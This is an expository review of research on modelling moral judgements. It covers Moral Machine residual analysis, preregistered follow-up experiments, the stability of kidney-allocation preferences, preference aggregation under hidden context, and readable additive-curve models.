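The usual way to find a missing feature is to look at a model's largest raw residuals, the dilemmas where its predictions are furthest from the data. But a raw residual combines the model's true error with chance variation in who happened to answer. Let f be the share of all potential respondents who would save the left group, g the weights model's prediction, and y the share among those who answered. Then

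y − g = (f − g) + ε

where ε is the chance variation. A smoothed residual replaces y with the network's prediction, h:

h − g = (f − g) + (h − f)

Both contain the true error, f − g. The raw residual adds chance variation to it, and the smoothed residual adds the network's own error. Averaging the squares over many dilemmas gives

Raw: E[(y − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + σ²

Smoothed: E[(h − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + 2E[(f − g)(h − f)] + E[(h − f)²]

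Here E means the average and σ² is the variance of ε. The first line has no middle term because chance variation is unrelated to the model's error. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that smoothed residuals track the true error better than raw ones when

2E[(f − g)(h − f)] + E[(h − f)²] < σ²

If the network's errors are unrelated to the weights model's, the first term is zero, and the network only has to be closer to the truth than the data are. Suppose that the weights model's true error is typically 5 percentage points, the chance variation in the data 10 and the network's error 3, and that all three average zero. The correlation with the true error is then 5/√(5² + 10²) = 0.45 for raw residuals and 5/√(5² + 3²) = 0.86 for smoothed ones.

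The condition isn't sufficient if the two models share mistakes. In the extreme case, the network's predictions equal the weights model's plus a small random error. The smoothed residuals are then small enough to satisfy the inequality, but they consist entirely of that random error, so they can't show what the weights model is missing.

Researchers can't check the condition directly because they don't know f. Agrawal and colleagues treated the network as good enough once it predicted better than the weights model. That is a different test, because it compares the network's errors with the weights model's instead of with the chance variation, which shrinks as more people answer. For a dilemma that splits 70 to 30, the standard deviation of the observed share is 46 percentage points with one answer, 4.6 with 100 and 0.46 with 10,000. The network is therefore most useful for dilemmas with few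 answers, since the observed share is usually the better reference when there are thousands.

Focusing on the largest raw residuals makes the noise worse. Among 100 normally distributed errors, the largest is typically about 2.7 standard deviations from zero, and among a million it is about 5. The more distinct dilemmas a dataset contains, the more flukes appear among the largest residuals.

Agrawal and colleagues showed the advantage of smoothing in a simulation where they knew the true curve. They generated noisy data from a polynomial, fitted a straight line as the simple theory, and trained a network on the same data. Once the network's error fell below the noise, the differences between its predictions and the line matched the line's true errors better than the differences between the data and the line did.

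### When 99.4% of people seemed to prefer the animals

The table shows the two largest raw residuals that Agrawal and colleagues found among dilemmas with at least 100 answers. In both dilemmas, the car is heading for the people, and the percentages are the shares of respondents who chose to kill them. Each residual is the reference minus the weights model's prediction.

| | Man, woman, girl and male executive, or a dog and three cats | Elderly woman and pregnant woman crossing illegally, or a dog and a cat crossing legally |
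| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers | 649 | 924 |
| Observed | 99.4% | 5.1% |
| Weights model | 11.5% | 59.1% |
| Direct network | 16.8% | 25.8% |
| Raw residual | +87.9 points | −54.0 points |
| Smoothed residual | +5.3 points | −33.3 points |

For the first dilemma, the network's prediction that 16.8% of people would choose to kill the humans is far more believable than the recorded 99.4%. Agrawal and colleagues found 44 other dilemmas in which the car was heading for some combination of men, women, girls and male executives, an equal number of animals stood on the other side, there was no signal, and at least fifty people had answered. In each of them, between 11.3% and 25.5% of people chose to kill the humans. If the 99.4% were correct, the first dilemma would be the weights model's worst failure.

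The weights model really is wrong about the second dilemma, but by less than the data for that dilemma suggest. In twelve similar dilemmas, 14.7% to 35.8% of people chose to kill the humans, which again fits the network's prediction.

Agrawal and colleagues attribute both cases to noise, but chance variation among respondents can't explain them. If the true share in the first dilemma were 16.8%, the share in a sample of 649 independent answers would have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The recorded share is more than 50 standard deviations from 16.8%. There was probably an error in collecting or recording the answers. For example, one visitor might have submitted the same answer hundreds of times. The equations above don't cover this kind of error, but a network can still help with it because it has to fit thousands of similar dilemmas with the same parameters.

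The network can mislead too. In one age dilemma that Agrawal and colleagues list, 52.3% of 5,758 people chose to kill the left group. The weights model predicted 63.5% and the network predicted 40.3%. With that many answers, chance would move the observed share by less than a point. Unless this record is also faulty, the weights model was wrong by 11 points, and the smoothed residual, which is the difference between the two predictions, was about twice as large at 23 points.

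### Four rounds of new features

Agrawal and colleagues started with the 22-weight model. Its largest smoothed residuals came from the kind of dilemma described earlier, in which the penalties for swerving and illegal crossing led it to favour an animal over a person. They added a feature that favours the human side whenever a dilemma sets humans against animals. Another cluster of residuals came from dilemmas that set old people against young people, which suggested a feature favouring the young.

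They then recognised these contrasts as two of the six the Moral Machine's designers had built into the dilemmas, and added the other four (number, gender, fitness and social status). In the second round, they introduced contrasts the designers hadn't used, such as criminals against animals, and pregnant women or doctors against other people. They also divided age into finer comparisons, such as adults against the old.

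The third round combined each contrast with either the crossing signal or the car's direction. The fourth combined all three, so the model could have a separate weight for, say, humans who face animals, are crossing illegally and are in the car's path.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC | Normalised AIC (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting weights model | 75.6% | 0.814 | 1.052 |
| Round 1: the designers' six contrasts | 76.0% | 0.823 | 1.021 |
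| Round 2: further contrasts | 76.4% | 0.825 | 1.019 |
| Round 3: two-way conjunctions | 76.4% | 0.829 | 1.003 |
| Round 4: three-way conjunctions | 76.8% | 0.830 | 0.999 |
| Direct network | 76.8% | 0.833 | 0.999 |

The final model matches the network on accuracy and AIC, and its AUC is slightly lower. Which rounds mattered depends on the measure. The second round raised accuracy by 0.4 points but hardly changed the AIC, while the third left accuracy unchanged and improved the AIC a lot. Two-way conjunctions must have made the predicted probabilities more realistic without changing many predictions about which side would win.

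Readers can use the published weights to follow a prediction. Suppose the car is heading for a man who is crossing illegally, and swerving would kill a cat that is crossing legally. If the model codes illegal crossing as −1, the log-odds of saving the man are as follows.

| Contribution | Log-odds |
| --- | --- |
| Man's weight minus cat's weight (0.339 − 0.285) | +0.054 |
| Man crossing illegally | −1.115 |
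| Saving him requires a swerve | −0.427 |
| Humans against animals, with its conjunctions (1.034 + 0.828 + 0.313 + 0.189) | +2.364 |
| **Total** | **+0.876** |

This gives a 71% chance that a person saves the man. The observed share was 69%. Without the contrast, the weights model in Agrawal and colleagues' 2019 study predicted 31%.

### Could an automatic search have found these features?

Agrawal and colleagues also tried the automatic search described earlier, which reduced 1,562 features to 181 but barely improved accuracy. The resulting model had an AIC of 1.040, worse than the 1.021 of the first-round model with six hand-picked contrasts. The remaining features are also hard to interpret. One lowers the value of a side that contains a woman, a pregnant woman and a male doctor, and another raises the value of a side with two doctors and a cat.

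The search failed mainly because it couldn't construct the right features. To tell whether a dilemma sets humans against animals, a model has to check which of the twenty characters are present on each side. Agrawal and colleagues estimate that an automatic search would need combinations of at least twenty inputs, and there are far too many such combinations to list. An algorithm that started with the same contrasts might have kept them, so the comparison doesn't show that people select features better than algorithms do.

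### Three experiments with new participants

Features found by searching a dataset may fit peculiarities of that dataset, so Agrawal and colleagues tested three of their findings on new people. They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 2,086 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks. Each person judged 28 dilemmas. Fourteen tested the hypotheses, nine added variety, and five were attention checks with a choice between killing everybody and killing nobody. The researchers excluded anyone who chose to kill everybody more than once.

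The first experiment tested whether people protect criminals less than other humans when the alternative is killing a dog. In the Moral Machine data, the humans-against-animals feature had made predictions worse when the humans were criminals. The experiment compared a criminal with a homeless man, an old man and an ordinary man, with the car on each side and under each of the three signal conditions. People saved the criminal less often in all 18 comparisons, by 9 to 24 percentage points, and every difference was statistically significant.

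Agrawal and colleagues interpret this as dehumanisation, in which people deny criminals a protection they give to other humans. But most participants (63% to 78%) still saved the criminal in every condition, and a low moral weight for criminals would also predict the experimental result without any special exclusion. The evidence for exclusion is the extra penalty the model needed for criminals facing animals, on top of their low weight. When there is no signal and the car is heading for the person, the final model adds 1.86 to the log-odds of saving a human rather than an animal, then subtracts 1.15 if the human is a criminal. A direct test would compare criminals with other people as well as with dogs, to see whether participants save criminals over dogs less often than their low weight predicts.

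The second experiment tested whether people excuse children for crossing illegally. Participants chose whether to save a child or an old person, either alone or with an adult added to each side. Agrawal and colleagues predicted that adding the adults would make people less willing to save the child's side when it was crossing illegally, and would make no significant difference otherwise.

Ten of the twelve predictions held. Adding adults made a significant difference in three of the four illegal-crossing comparisons. The exception was a girl in the car's path, where the shares were 70% and 65% (p = 0.15). They had also predicted no difference for a boy crossing legally in the car's path, but the shares, 83% and 77%, differed significantly (p = 0.013).

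The column labels in the supplement's table are probably swapped. As labelled, children appear to get more support when they are with an adult, but the text and the original Moral Machine data both show the opposite. If so, adding adults lowered support for the child's side by an average of 6.5 points when that side was crossing illegally and 2 points otherwise. The difference between these averages is about 2.8 standard errors if all the answers are independent, so the interaction is probably real. But the illegal-crossing effects were 5 to 8 points, about half the 11 to 13 points in the Moral Machine data.

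People may be responding to the number of offenders rather than excusing children, because adding an adult to the child's side also increases the number of people breaking the law from one to two. Agrawal and colleagues' weights model has a single penalty for the whole side, but Kim and colleagues count the people who cross on red, so a simple sum in their model would predict more blame for two offenders. Adding a second child instead of an adult could separate these explanations, but the experiment didn't include that condition.

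The third experiment was about pedestrians who cross where there is no signal. Agrawal and colleagues had noticed that respondents treated such a pedestrian in the car's path as halfway between a legal and an illegal crosser if the pedestrian was a woman or an athlete, but almost like an illegal crosser if the pedestrian was a man or a large person. They predicted that, with no signal, the share of respondents saving the less favoured person would fall below the average of the legal and illegal shares. For the favoured person, they predicted no significant difference from that average, and all eight predictions held.

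| Person in the car's path | Saved, no signal | Saved, average of legal and illegal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Man | 14% | 25% |
| Old man | 19% | 27% |
| Large man | 15% | 27% |
| Large woman | 16% | 26% |
| Woman | 55% | 50% |
| Old woman | 55% | 50% |
| Male athlete | 44% | 46% |
| Female athlete | 47% | 42% |

Agrawal and colleagues conjecture that people want to save the favoured person and so give her the benefit of the doubt, while assuming that the other person was probably breaking the law.

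Part of the pattern would appear even if the signal affected everybody's utility equally, because the logistic function is curved. Suppose 14% of people save the man when there is no signal, and the signal changes the log-odds in either direction by 1.115, its general weight in the final model. Then 33% would save him if he crossed legally and 5% if he crossed illegally. The average of these is 19%, which is 5 points above 14%, so the curve alone produces 5 of the 11 points between the man's two figures. The curve is almost straight near 50%, so it produces almost no gap for the woman. Comparing log-odds instead of percentages would remove this effect.

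The experiments confirm that these patterns also occur among people who didn't choose to visit the Moral Machine website, but they don't show that a network was necessary to find them. The network helped Agrawal and colleagues decide which dilemmas to examine. The corresponding dilemmas in the original data each had more than 1,500 answers, so anyone who already knew which ones to examine could have seen the patterns directly.

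### How much did the network contribute?

The six contrasts from the first round account for 0.031 of the 0.053 improvement in AIC. A researcher who had read how the Moral Machine's designers built their dilemmas could have added all six without training a network. Agrawal and colleagues did find two of them using the smoothed residuals, which is a useful check that the method can recover structure known to be there. The later rounds are better evidence that it can find something new, because the designers hadn't singled out criminals facing animals or children crossing with adults.

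The choice of features also depends on the researchers' judgement. Agrawal and colleagues read through the largest residuals, grouped the dilemmas by eye and decided what each group had in common. Another team could group them differently and find other principles that predict equally well. Agrawal and colleagues defend human judgement as a safeguard against features that predict for the wrong reasons. They cite medical-imaging networks that learned to recognise which hospital an image came from, a clue that a person choosing features would be likely to reject.

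The final model is also much harder to read than the one it replaced. Its published list has 211 weights, the original 22 plus nine for each of 21 contrasts, compared with the 181 left by the automatic search. The names are easier to understand than those from the search, but they can mislead. A man's weight is 0.339, a dog's is 0.333 and an old man's is 0.271, so someone who read only the character weights would conclude that people value dogs more than old men. Most of the preference for humans is now in the contrast features, so a character's weight no longer measures how much that character counts overall.

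Many of the weights don't have a unique value either. The nine weights for humans against animals describe only six situations, since the car can be heading for either side and the humans can be crossing legally, illegally or with no signal. As with the overlapping features described earlier, different sets of weights can produce the same predictions. In all 21 contrasts, the main weight equals the difference between the two weights for the car's direction, to within rounding. For humans against animals, the difference is 0.828 − (−0.207) = 1.035, and the main weight is 1.034. A fitting procedure that penalises large weights would produce this pattern, so the way the effect is split between these weights is not evidence about respondents. It is safer to interpret the sum of all the weights that apply in a situation, as in the example of the man and the cat.

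### Letting a language model revise the theory

In *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) try to automate the step that Agrawal and colleagues did by hand. They call the manual approach the "method of staring". They point out that few researchers have enough data to train a network for every new task. They therefore use Centaur, the language model trained on choices from many psychology experiments, as the reference. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, revises the theory.

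They tested the method on judgements about products, not moral dilemmas. Participants made 96 choices between two fictitious products, each approved or rejected by four experts of differing reliability. The starting theories were three short computer programs. One counted the experts' approvals equally, another weighted them by reliability, and the third mostly followed the most reliable expert who rated the two products differently. In each round, Qwen3-32B received the program and a list of choices that Centaur had predicted better than the program did, then rewrote the program.

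After five rounds, the programs had an average AIC of 80.7, compared with 72.5 for Centaur (lower is better). The best program scored 71.7. It gave extra weight to the most reliable expert, a compromise between adding up all the ratings and following one expert. Its narrow lead over Centaur is weak evidence of a better theory, because it was the best of thirty runs and was scored on the same choices that had guided the revisions.

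The automated method also reintroduces some of the noise that smoothed residuals remove, because it compares how well the two models predicted each individual answer. Suppose 90% of people would choose product A, the program predicts 90% and Centaur predicts 60%. If someone picks B, Centaur has the lower loss on that choice (0.92 against 2.30), so the method lists the choice as a failure of the program, even though the program's prediction was correct. Comparing the two predicted probabilities directly would avoid favouring Centaur because of one person's unusual answer, but it would still count the difference as the program's error when Centaur was wrong.

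*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* describes a partly automated version of this method on the same kind of task. A language model proposed a strategy in words, and the researchers turned it into a formal model. They then examined choices that Centaur, the paper's foundation model, predicted accurately and the formal model didn't, and used them to design a readable model that predicted as well as Centaur.

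Any method that corrects a theory against a network is limited by that network. If the network learns a quirk of how one dataset was collected, the corrected theory will include it. TU Darmstadt's *Dataset bias in machine learned theories of economic decisions* raises this concern about networks trained on people's choices between gambles. Automating the revisions makes new theories easy to produce, but each one still needs testing on people whose choices weren't used to build it, as Agrawal and colleagues did with their recruits.

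## Do the estimated weights describe how people judge?

A weights model can predict every choice a person makes without describing how that person decides. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, a study of who should get a donated kidney, include an artificial decision-maker that makes a good example. It gives the kidney to the patient with more child dependents. If the patients tie, it picks the one who drank less, then the one with fewer serious crimes, then the one who would gain more years of life. It never adds anything up, yet a weighted sum makes the same choices:

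utility = 27 × dependents − 9 × drinking − 3 × crimes + 1 × life gained

Each feature has three levels, coded 0, 1 or 2. One extra dependent adds 27, and the other three features together can shift the difference by at most 2 × (9 + 3 + 1) = 26, so the sum agrees with the rule on all 6,561 possible comparisons. Under the rule, a difference in drinking never outweighs a dependent, but someone reading the weights would conclude that a large enough difference could. The sum and the rule would give different answers only if the drinking scale went higher. A difference of four steps, for example, would add 36, more than the 27 for one dependent.

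Accuracy alone therefore can't show whether people add up weights. Better evidence comes from asking people to explain their choices, repeating a question on another day, and offering options missing from the original dilemmas.

### Thresholds, tallies and conditional rules

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025). They asked each person to imagine sitting on a hospital committee that sets the rules for allocating kidneys. Participants first discussed which features of a patient should count. They then chose one patient from each of three pairs, explaining their reasons as they went. In the first pair, two features the participant had called relevant favoured different patients. The other two pairs were the same for everyone and came from Boerstler and colleagues' study, where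 many people had wavered over them.

Half of the participants used thresholds or transformed a feature in some other way. Three treated dependents as a yes-or-no question, so two children counted no more than one. Several ignored small differences, including one who disregarded a two-year gap in waiting time and decided on years of life. When the choice was hard, some decided by a single feature, while others tallied points for each patient. Two said that a patient's dependents matter only if the children are young or the patient is.

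The interview may have prompted some of these rules. The interviewers told participants that people on dialysis live five to ten years on average, and several participants then treated waiting time as important only within that range. A sample of 20 people is enough to show that such rules exist, but too small to show how common they are.

Suppose people apply a threshold, so that having any dependents adds 1.0 to a patient's log-odds of being chosen, however many there are. A researcher then fits a model in which each dependent adds the same weight, using equal numbers of three comparisons between otherwise identical patients. The best-fitting weight is about 0.49.

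| Dependents | Person chooses the patient with more | Weights model predicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 against 0 | 73% | 62% |
| 2 against 0 | 73% | 73% |
| 2 against 1 | 50% | 62% |

The model always picks the patient with more dependents, which is right 65% of the time, and a model that included the threshold could be no more accurate. But the weight misdescribes how this person judges, because they give the first dependent a weight of 1.0 and the second no weight.

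Some rules that sound conditional are compatible with fixed weights. One participant reported putting more weight on waiting time in the third pair because the patients were more alike in other respects. But in a weighted sum, waiting time decides more cases when the other differences are small, even if its weight stays the same. To show that the weight changes, a study would have to find that an extra year of waiting shifts the log-odds by a different amount when the patients are otherwise alike than when they are not.

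A direct network can learn a threshold if it has enough answers, so it can avoid the prediction errors in the table. But *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, which proposes two-stage models in response to the interviews, points out that a network would represent the threshold as a roughly equivalent but opaque calculation. A network trained on everyone's answers together would also blend many people's thresholds into one average response.

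Participants worried about this kind of mismatch in AI generally. One said, "they don't think like a human. They don't think like me", and feared that a machine would rank priorities differently. Others worried about errors, bias or a lack of empathy. Thirteen of the 20 participants thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, and 17 wanted it used cautiously. One welcomed leaving the "cold math" to a computer to avoid feeling guilty about the result.

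### The same question on another day

Boerstler and colleagues tested whether people give the same answer when a question is repeated. They ran two studies, each with up to ten sessions over two weeks and 60 pairs of patients per session. Every session included the same six pairs, with the patients and features reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise. The analysis covers 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

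People gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time on the pairs where nearly everyone agreed, but gave a different answer 10% to 14% of the time on the four most divisive pairs. Only 5 of the 52 people in the second study were perfectly consistent on all six pairs.

These rates understate how often two answers conflict. Someone who picks patient A 80% of the time departs from their usual answer 20% of the time, but two of their answers chosen at random will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Based on the published averages and standard deviations, two answers from the same person to a divisive pair in the second study would differ about 20% of the time.

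Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause. The second study asked people to confirm each choice, and they changed it in fewer than 2% of cases. Their unusual answers to the divisive pairs also took one to five seconds longer on average than their usual ones.

A weights model can allow for this wavering because it predicts probabilities. Boerstler and colleagues found that the fitted weights also help to predict who will waver. On the divisive pairs, people were more consistent when their weights put the two patients further apart (a correlation of 0.43). The answers to the repeated pairs were also used to fit the weights, which could inflate that correlation. But *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), which reports a larger study, left its repeated pairs out when estimating weights and also found more wavering when the two patients were closer together.

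Weights that themselves changed from day to day would be a more serious problem. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions over every possible pair of patients. In the second study, two logistic models of the same person agreed on 83% of pairs on average, compared with 89% for an artificial decision-maker that always followed a fixed rule. Boerstler and colleagues take the gap as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next.

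Randomness in people's answers is a simpler possible explanation for the gap. A real person with constant weights still gives some random answers, and with only 60 answers per session, that randomness would make the fitted models differ. The artificial decision-maker has no such randomness, so a fairer benchmark would be a simulated person with fixed weights and a realistic amount of it.

Models of different people agreed on 78% of pairs, only slightly less than single-session models of the same person. This gap probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions and so contained less noise.

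The larger study provides better evidence of real change. Keswani and colleagues analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions, judging pairs of patients described by eight features. On average, people departed from their usual answers 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Models fitted to two sessions agreed less when the sessions were further apart, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). A constant level of randomness wouldn't produce that trend, so some people's weights probably did shift.

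Why the weights shift matters to anyone who wants to use them. Many of the more consistent participants came to rely on fewer features over the sessions. They might have been getting tired, which would make their early answers a better guide to their values, or working out what mattered to them, which would make the later answers better. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that we can't tell which explanation is right from a record of choices.

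Unstable answers are as much of a problem for neural networks. Keswani and colleagues trained networks on each person's own answers, and the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. For the least stable people, a network trained on one session also tended to be less accurate the further ahead it predicted. Unstable answers also limit how accurate any model can be. On the divisive pairs in Boerstler and colleagues' second study, even a model that always predicted each person's usual answer would have been right only 86% to 88% of the time.

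### One set of weights for people who disagree

A model that gives everyone the same weights may not describe anyone's actual weights. In the earlier example of a population split 80 to 20, a pooled model gives a feature a weight of −0.35, although each person's weight is either −1 or +5.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analyse this problem in general. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but isn't among the model's inputs, such as who is answering or what standard they are applying. They prove that fitting one utility per option to answers affected by hidden context ranks the options by Borda count, the voting rule mentioned earlier, in which each ballot gives an option one point for every rival ranked below it.

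Suppose 100 people compare three kidney patients: one who has waited a long time, a parent and a young patient. Sixty rank them in that order. The other forty rank the parent first, the young patient second and the long-waiting patient last. Everyone judges every pair, and a researcher fits one utility to each patient.

| Pair | Choose the first patient | Fitted model predicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
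| Long-waiting patient or parent | 60% | 42% |
| Long-waiting patient or young patient | 60% | 78% |
| Parent or young patient | 100% | 82% |

The fitted utilities are 0 for the parent, −0.31 for the long-waiting patient and −1.55 for the young patient. None of the 100 people ranks the patients in this order. The model also mispredicts the majority's choice on the first pair.

This happens because the cross-entropy loss is lowest when each patient's predicted number of wins matches the actual number. The parent wins 140 comparisons, the long-waiting patient 120 and the young patient 40. Raising a patient's utility raises that patient's predicted wins, so the utilities must rank the patients in the same order as their wins, which are also their Borda points.

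The theorem assumes unlimited data, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, and a utility for each option that can take any value. The Moral Machine doesn't meet these conditions. Some of its dilemmas appeared much more often than others, and a model with a few shared weights can't give every group of characters its own utility. The moral weights described earlier may therefore not match the Borda count exactly, but they still have to combine the judgements of people who disagree.

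Whether a network has the same problem depends on its structure. A shared scorer gives each option one utility, so the theorem applies to it. A joint network can learn the correct shares of 60%, 60% and 100%, because it doesn't have to derive them from three utilities. But its output still doesn't show whether a 60–40 split comes from two groups with firm and opposite views or from 100 people who all waver.

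Comparisons also don't measure how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most users are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so their feedback trains the chatbot to mention it less. To use invented numbers, if 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from seeing the information and 20% gain 20, showing it has an average benefit of 3.2 units, yet 80% of the comparisons go against it. They prove that no method based only on comparisons can always recover the ranking by average utility, however flexible the model. The ranking learned from comparisons does match the ranking by average utility under some conditions, for example if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same suitable distribution for every option. That condition fails when a minority cares intensely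 about one option.

If researchers know who gave each answer, they can estimate separate weights for each person, as the hierarchical model does. If they don't, they may still be able to detect that the answers reflect a mixture of standards. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models to estimate a range of utilities for each option instead of a single value. They used comparisons of chatbot replies, some judged for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. In one version of the model, differences between the replies accounted for 89% of the variation in utility for the helpfulness comparisons and 77% for the harmlessness comparisons, but only 53% when the two sets were combined. A similar drop in moral data could be a sign that people were applying different standards.

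### What a forced choice leaves out

Every Moral Machine dilemma required visitors to choose who would die. Bigman and Gray tested whether people would express the same preferences if they could ask for equal treatment. They asked people in the United States and Britain how self-driving cars should be programmed, and analysed the answers of the 2,352 who passed their attention checks. One group had to choose, for example, between killing men to save women and killing women to save men. The other group could also choose to treat both equally.

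In the first group, 87.7% chose to save women, while 97.9% of the second group chose equal treatment. The same people can hold both views. If nearly everyone slightly prefers saving women, a large majority will choose to save them when forced to pick, even though most would choose equal treatment if they could.

The wording may have made equal treatment more attractive, since the first two options mentioned killing and the third didn't. Bigman and Gray therefore ran a second study in which the third option was for the car to decide who to save and who to kill without considering the feature. Large majorities still chose this option for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%), but 53.1% preferred to spare people who were obeying the law. In a third study, 89.9% preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people, to one that also considered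 personal features.

In their *Reply to* Bigman and Gray, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues accept that how people are asked can affect their answers, but argue that the alternative has its own biases. They note that the less favourable wording in the second study reduced support for equal treatment by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. They also argue that visitors who thought a car should ignore age could have ignored it themselves when answering. If millions had done so, the estimated preference for the young would have disappeared. That is true, but somebody who wants cars to ignore age might still use it to decide when the only alternative is an arbitrary choice.

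The reply's strongest evidence comes from a previously unpublished part of the Moral Machine. After judging thirteen dilemmas, visitors could adjust a slider for each of the nine factors, with the midpoint meaning no preference. As a group, the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider still showed clear preferences for saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, the young over the old, and legal over illegal crossers. The most common position was the midpoint for gender, fitness, swerving, and passengers versus pedestrians. These four preferences had also been weak in the Moral Machine's earlier results.

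Social status was the exception. In the dilemmas, people tended to save higher-status characters, but on the sliders they most often chose equality. Awad and colleagues suggest that the dilemmas revealed a bias that people wouldn't want a car to act on.

The sliders started at positions estimated from each person's answers, which may have pulled the final positions towards those answers. To reduce this problem, Awad and colleagues also analysed each slider using only the people who had moved it, and found a similar pattern. On balance, the evidence supports Bigman and Gray on status and gender, but the two methods still give different results on age.

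Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that people want impartiality, meaning that personal characteristics don't influence the decision. Impartiality only excludes reasons, so the car still needs a rule such as staying on course, choosing at random or alternating. When they offered people these three rules in dilemmas about age, status and gender, staying on course was the most attractive. A weights model can represent that preference with weights of zero for personal features and a negative weight for swerving.

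A preference for chance is harder to explain with a model that assigns each outcome a utility. Matros, Bilen and Matros (2026) studied crashes that set one life against many, and across three experiments they found robust support for a rule that gives passengers and pedestrians equal chances of survival. If saving one group has a utility of 2 and saving the other has a utility of 1, a coin toss between them has an expected utility of 1.5, so it can never be the best option. People who prefer the coin toss evidently care about who dies and also about how the car decides, which the Moral Machine's scenario parameters don't describe.

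A direct network has the same limitation. Both kinds of model learn from choices between two deaths, so even a network that predicted those choices perfectly would contain no information about how many people would have preferred a third option. Researchers would have to ask people new questions to find that out.

### Weights as summaries

Supporters of weights models can reply that a weight is meant to measure how much the log-odds of a choice change when a feature changes, not to describe a thought. That measurement can be useful even if people don't decide by weighing features. Awad and colleagues defend the Moral Machine along these lines, as a way to measure how priorities compare when they conflict, something that questions about one priority at a time don't measure.

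The interviews also give some support for weights as a description of how people judge. Keswani and colleagues asked participants how well five strategies matched their own thinking, including going with their gut and choosing the option they would least regret. Most gave the highest ratings to if-then rules and to adding up weights, and many picked weights as the closest match. But participants could say only which features mattered more, not by how much, and many confused the strategy they had used with the one they would recommend as a policy. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that people's stated reasons may also leave out considerations that affected their choices.

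How good a summary has to be depends on its use. Boerstler and colleagues accept that asking people once may be enough when 80–90% consistency will do or one option is clearly better. For decisions as serious as allocating kidneys, they want researchers to repeat the questions to check that the answers are stable.

A summary also depends on which dilemmas people answered. In the example of the person who cares only whether a patient has any dependents, the fitted weight was 0.49 because the three comparisons were equally common. With the same values, the weight would have been 1.0 if every comparison had been between one dependent and none, and 0 if every comparison had been between two dependents and one. Researchers can check for this by refitting the weights on a different mix of dilemmas. A weight that changes a lot is a poor guide to new dilemmas. Sivill makes the related point that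 the results of models of moral judgement can be interpreted only relative to the assumptions built into them.

The difference between summarising people's judgements and describing how they make them matters most when a machine has to explain a decision made on someone's behalf. A readable model can still give the wrong reason. If the person in the example were told that a patient's second child had added 0.49 to the score, they could follow the calculation but would still reject the explanation.

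## Can one model be both flexible and readable?

A weights model adds the same amount for each dependent a kidney patient has, so it misdescribes someone who cares only whether the patient has any. A direct network can learn that threshold, but a reader can't find it among the network's parameters. Several designs each relax the weighted sum in one way and keep the rest of the model readable.

### A curve for each feature

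In a weights model, each feature's contribution to the utility is a straight line. An additive model with learned curves lets each line bend and still adds up the results:

utility = h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + …

For the person with the threshold, the fitted weights model added 0, 0.49 and 0.98 for zero, one and two dependents. A curve could add 0, 1 and 1, and a plot of it would show that the second dependent makes no difference.

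Cousins, Keswani and colleagues develop this idea in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, prompted by the rules of thumb that people had described in interviews. Their model first passes each feature of each patient through a learned curve, which represents how the person simplifies that feature. It then adds up the results for each patient and bases its prediction on the difference between the totals. A feature's curve can also depend on the value of one other feature, so extra years of life could count for more if the patient has no dependents.

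The extra flexibility adds few parameters when each feature has only a few levels. In one of the kidney studies, each patient is described by four features with three levels each. Only differences in utility matter, so a curve with three levels needs two parameters.

| Model | Numbers to estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Weighted sum | 4 |
| A curve for each feature | 8 |
| Curves that depend on one other feature | 20 |
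| A separate utility for each of the 81 possible patients | 80 |

People in that study gave about 383 usable answers each, which is plenty for 20 numbers.

### What the axioms require

Cousins and colleagues derive their model from five axioms about the probability that a person chooses one option over another:

- **Order doesn't matter.** Someone who picks A over B 70% of the time picks B over A 30% of the time, whichever comes first.
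- **Weak transitivity.** The probability of picking A over C follows from the probabilities for A over B and B over C, by one continuous formula that works for all options.
- **Continuity.** For any option and any probability between 0 and 1, there is a second option that would produce exactly that probability.
- **Separate changes combine.** The effect of changing two features at once follows from the effects of changing each one alone.
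- **Separate changes combine within a context.** This is a looser version of the previous axiom, which applies only while certain context features stay the same.

Their main theorem is that the first three axioms force choices to depend on a difference of scores:

P(A over C) = σ(u(A) − u(C))

Here u is an option's score and σ is an S-shaped curve, such as the logistic function. To see why, imagine a long chain of patients, each very slightly preferable to the next. Under weak transitivity, the preference between any two patients depends only on the number of steps between them, so a patient's position in the chain can serve as their score. With the logistic function, if someone picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, each step adds 1 to the log-odds, so they must pick A over C 88% of the time.

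The fourth axiom makes the score a sum of curves, one per feature. Replacing it with the fifth lets the curves depend on the context features. If the curves are also straight lines and σ is logistic, the result is the familiar weights model.

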